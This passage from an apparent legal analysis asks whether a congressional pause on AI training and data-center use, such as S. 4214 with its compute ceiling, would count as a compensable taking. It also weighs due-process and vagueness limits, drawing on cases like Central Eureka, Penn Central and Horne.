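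The decision helps the government less than its facts suggest. The Board acted under wartime powers to allocate scarce materials, not under the commerce power, and Burton stressed that war imposes far greater burdens on people than lost income. The Board's authority to issue the order was also doubtful. Chief Judge Marvin Jones, who would have denied compensation in the Court of Claims, conceded that the statute did not authorize a direct order to close (Jones, in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States*). He would have upheld the order because its limits on using materials would have closed the mines anyway.

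### Idle data centers

Courts would judge a peacetime suspension under the three-factor test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The factors are the economic impact of the rule, its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

A data center owner would usually lose less than a mine owner on the first factor, because chips that cannot train a new model can still run old ones for paying customers, while a gold mine has no such alternative. But gold stays in the ground until the order ends, while chips become outdated. If a chip is useful for five years, a halt as long as the gold order would use up more than half its life. S. 4214 would also prevent owners from finishing half-built data centers, and they would have a stronger claim than owners of working ones.

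In a takings claim, the strength of a company's investment expectations would depend on when it invested, since a company that bought chips after Congress began debating a halt took a known risk. The character of the government's action favors the government, because a halt would be a general safety rule and the government would neither occupy the buildings nor use the chips. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court also refused to treat a 32-month moratorium on building as automatically a taking.

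Congress should avoid taking possession of property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court required payment when a federal programme made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, but it distinguished that requirement from a limit on production, even if both cost the grower the same. A cap on training is a limit on production, while an order to surrender chips or weights would look more like the raisin programme.

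A successful takings claim normally leads to compensation but leaves the law in force, so it could make a long suspension expensive. Congress could reduce the risk with a fixed end date, time to wind down and a hardship appeal like the one in the gold order.

### Fair procedure and fair warning

Due process adds little protection against the suspension itself. Courts uphold economic rules that are rationally related to a legitimate interest, and preventing dangerous models easily qualifies. Mark and Scher discuss the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states, but the Fifth Amendment applies the same standard to Congress. They see more risk in a licensing system, where a developer may be entitled to notice and a hearing before an agency refuses or withdraws approval. The statute should state when that entitlement begins. Hearings would delay individual decisions but not a general halt.

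Criminal penalties require more careful drafting, because people must be able to tell what the law forbids. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations gives fair warning, since engineers can calculate the size of a run before they start it. The Sanders and Casar bill's definition of superintelligence is less clear, because an engineer may not know whether a model beats people at most tasks until after training it, and experts could disagree even then. A court could find the definition too vague to support a conviction while leaving the numerical pause in force. Congress could avoid this by having an agency publish specific tests in advance and punishing only developers who knowingly continued after a model failed them.
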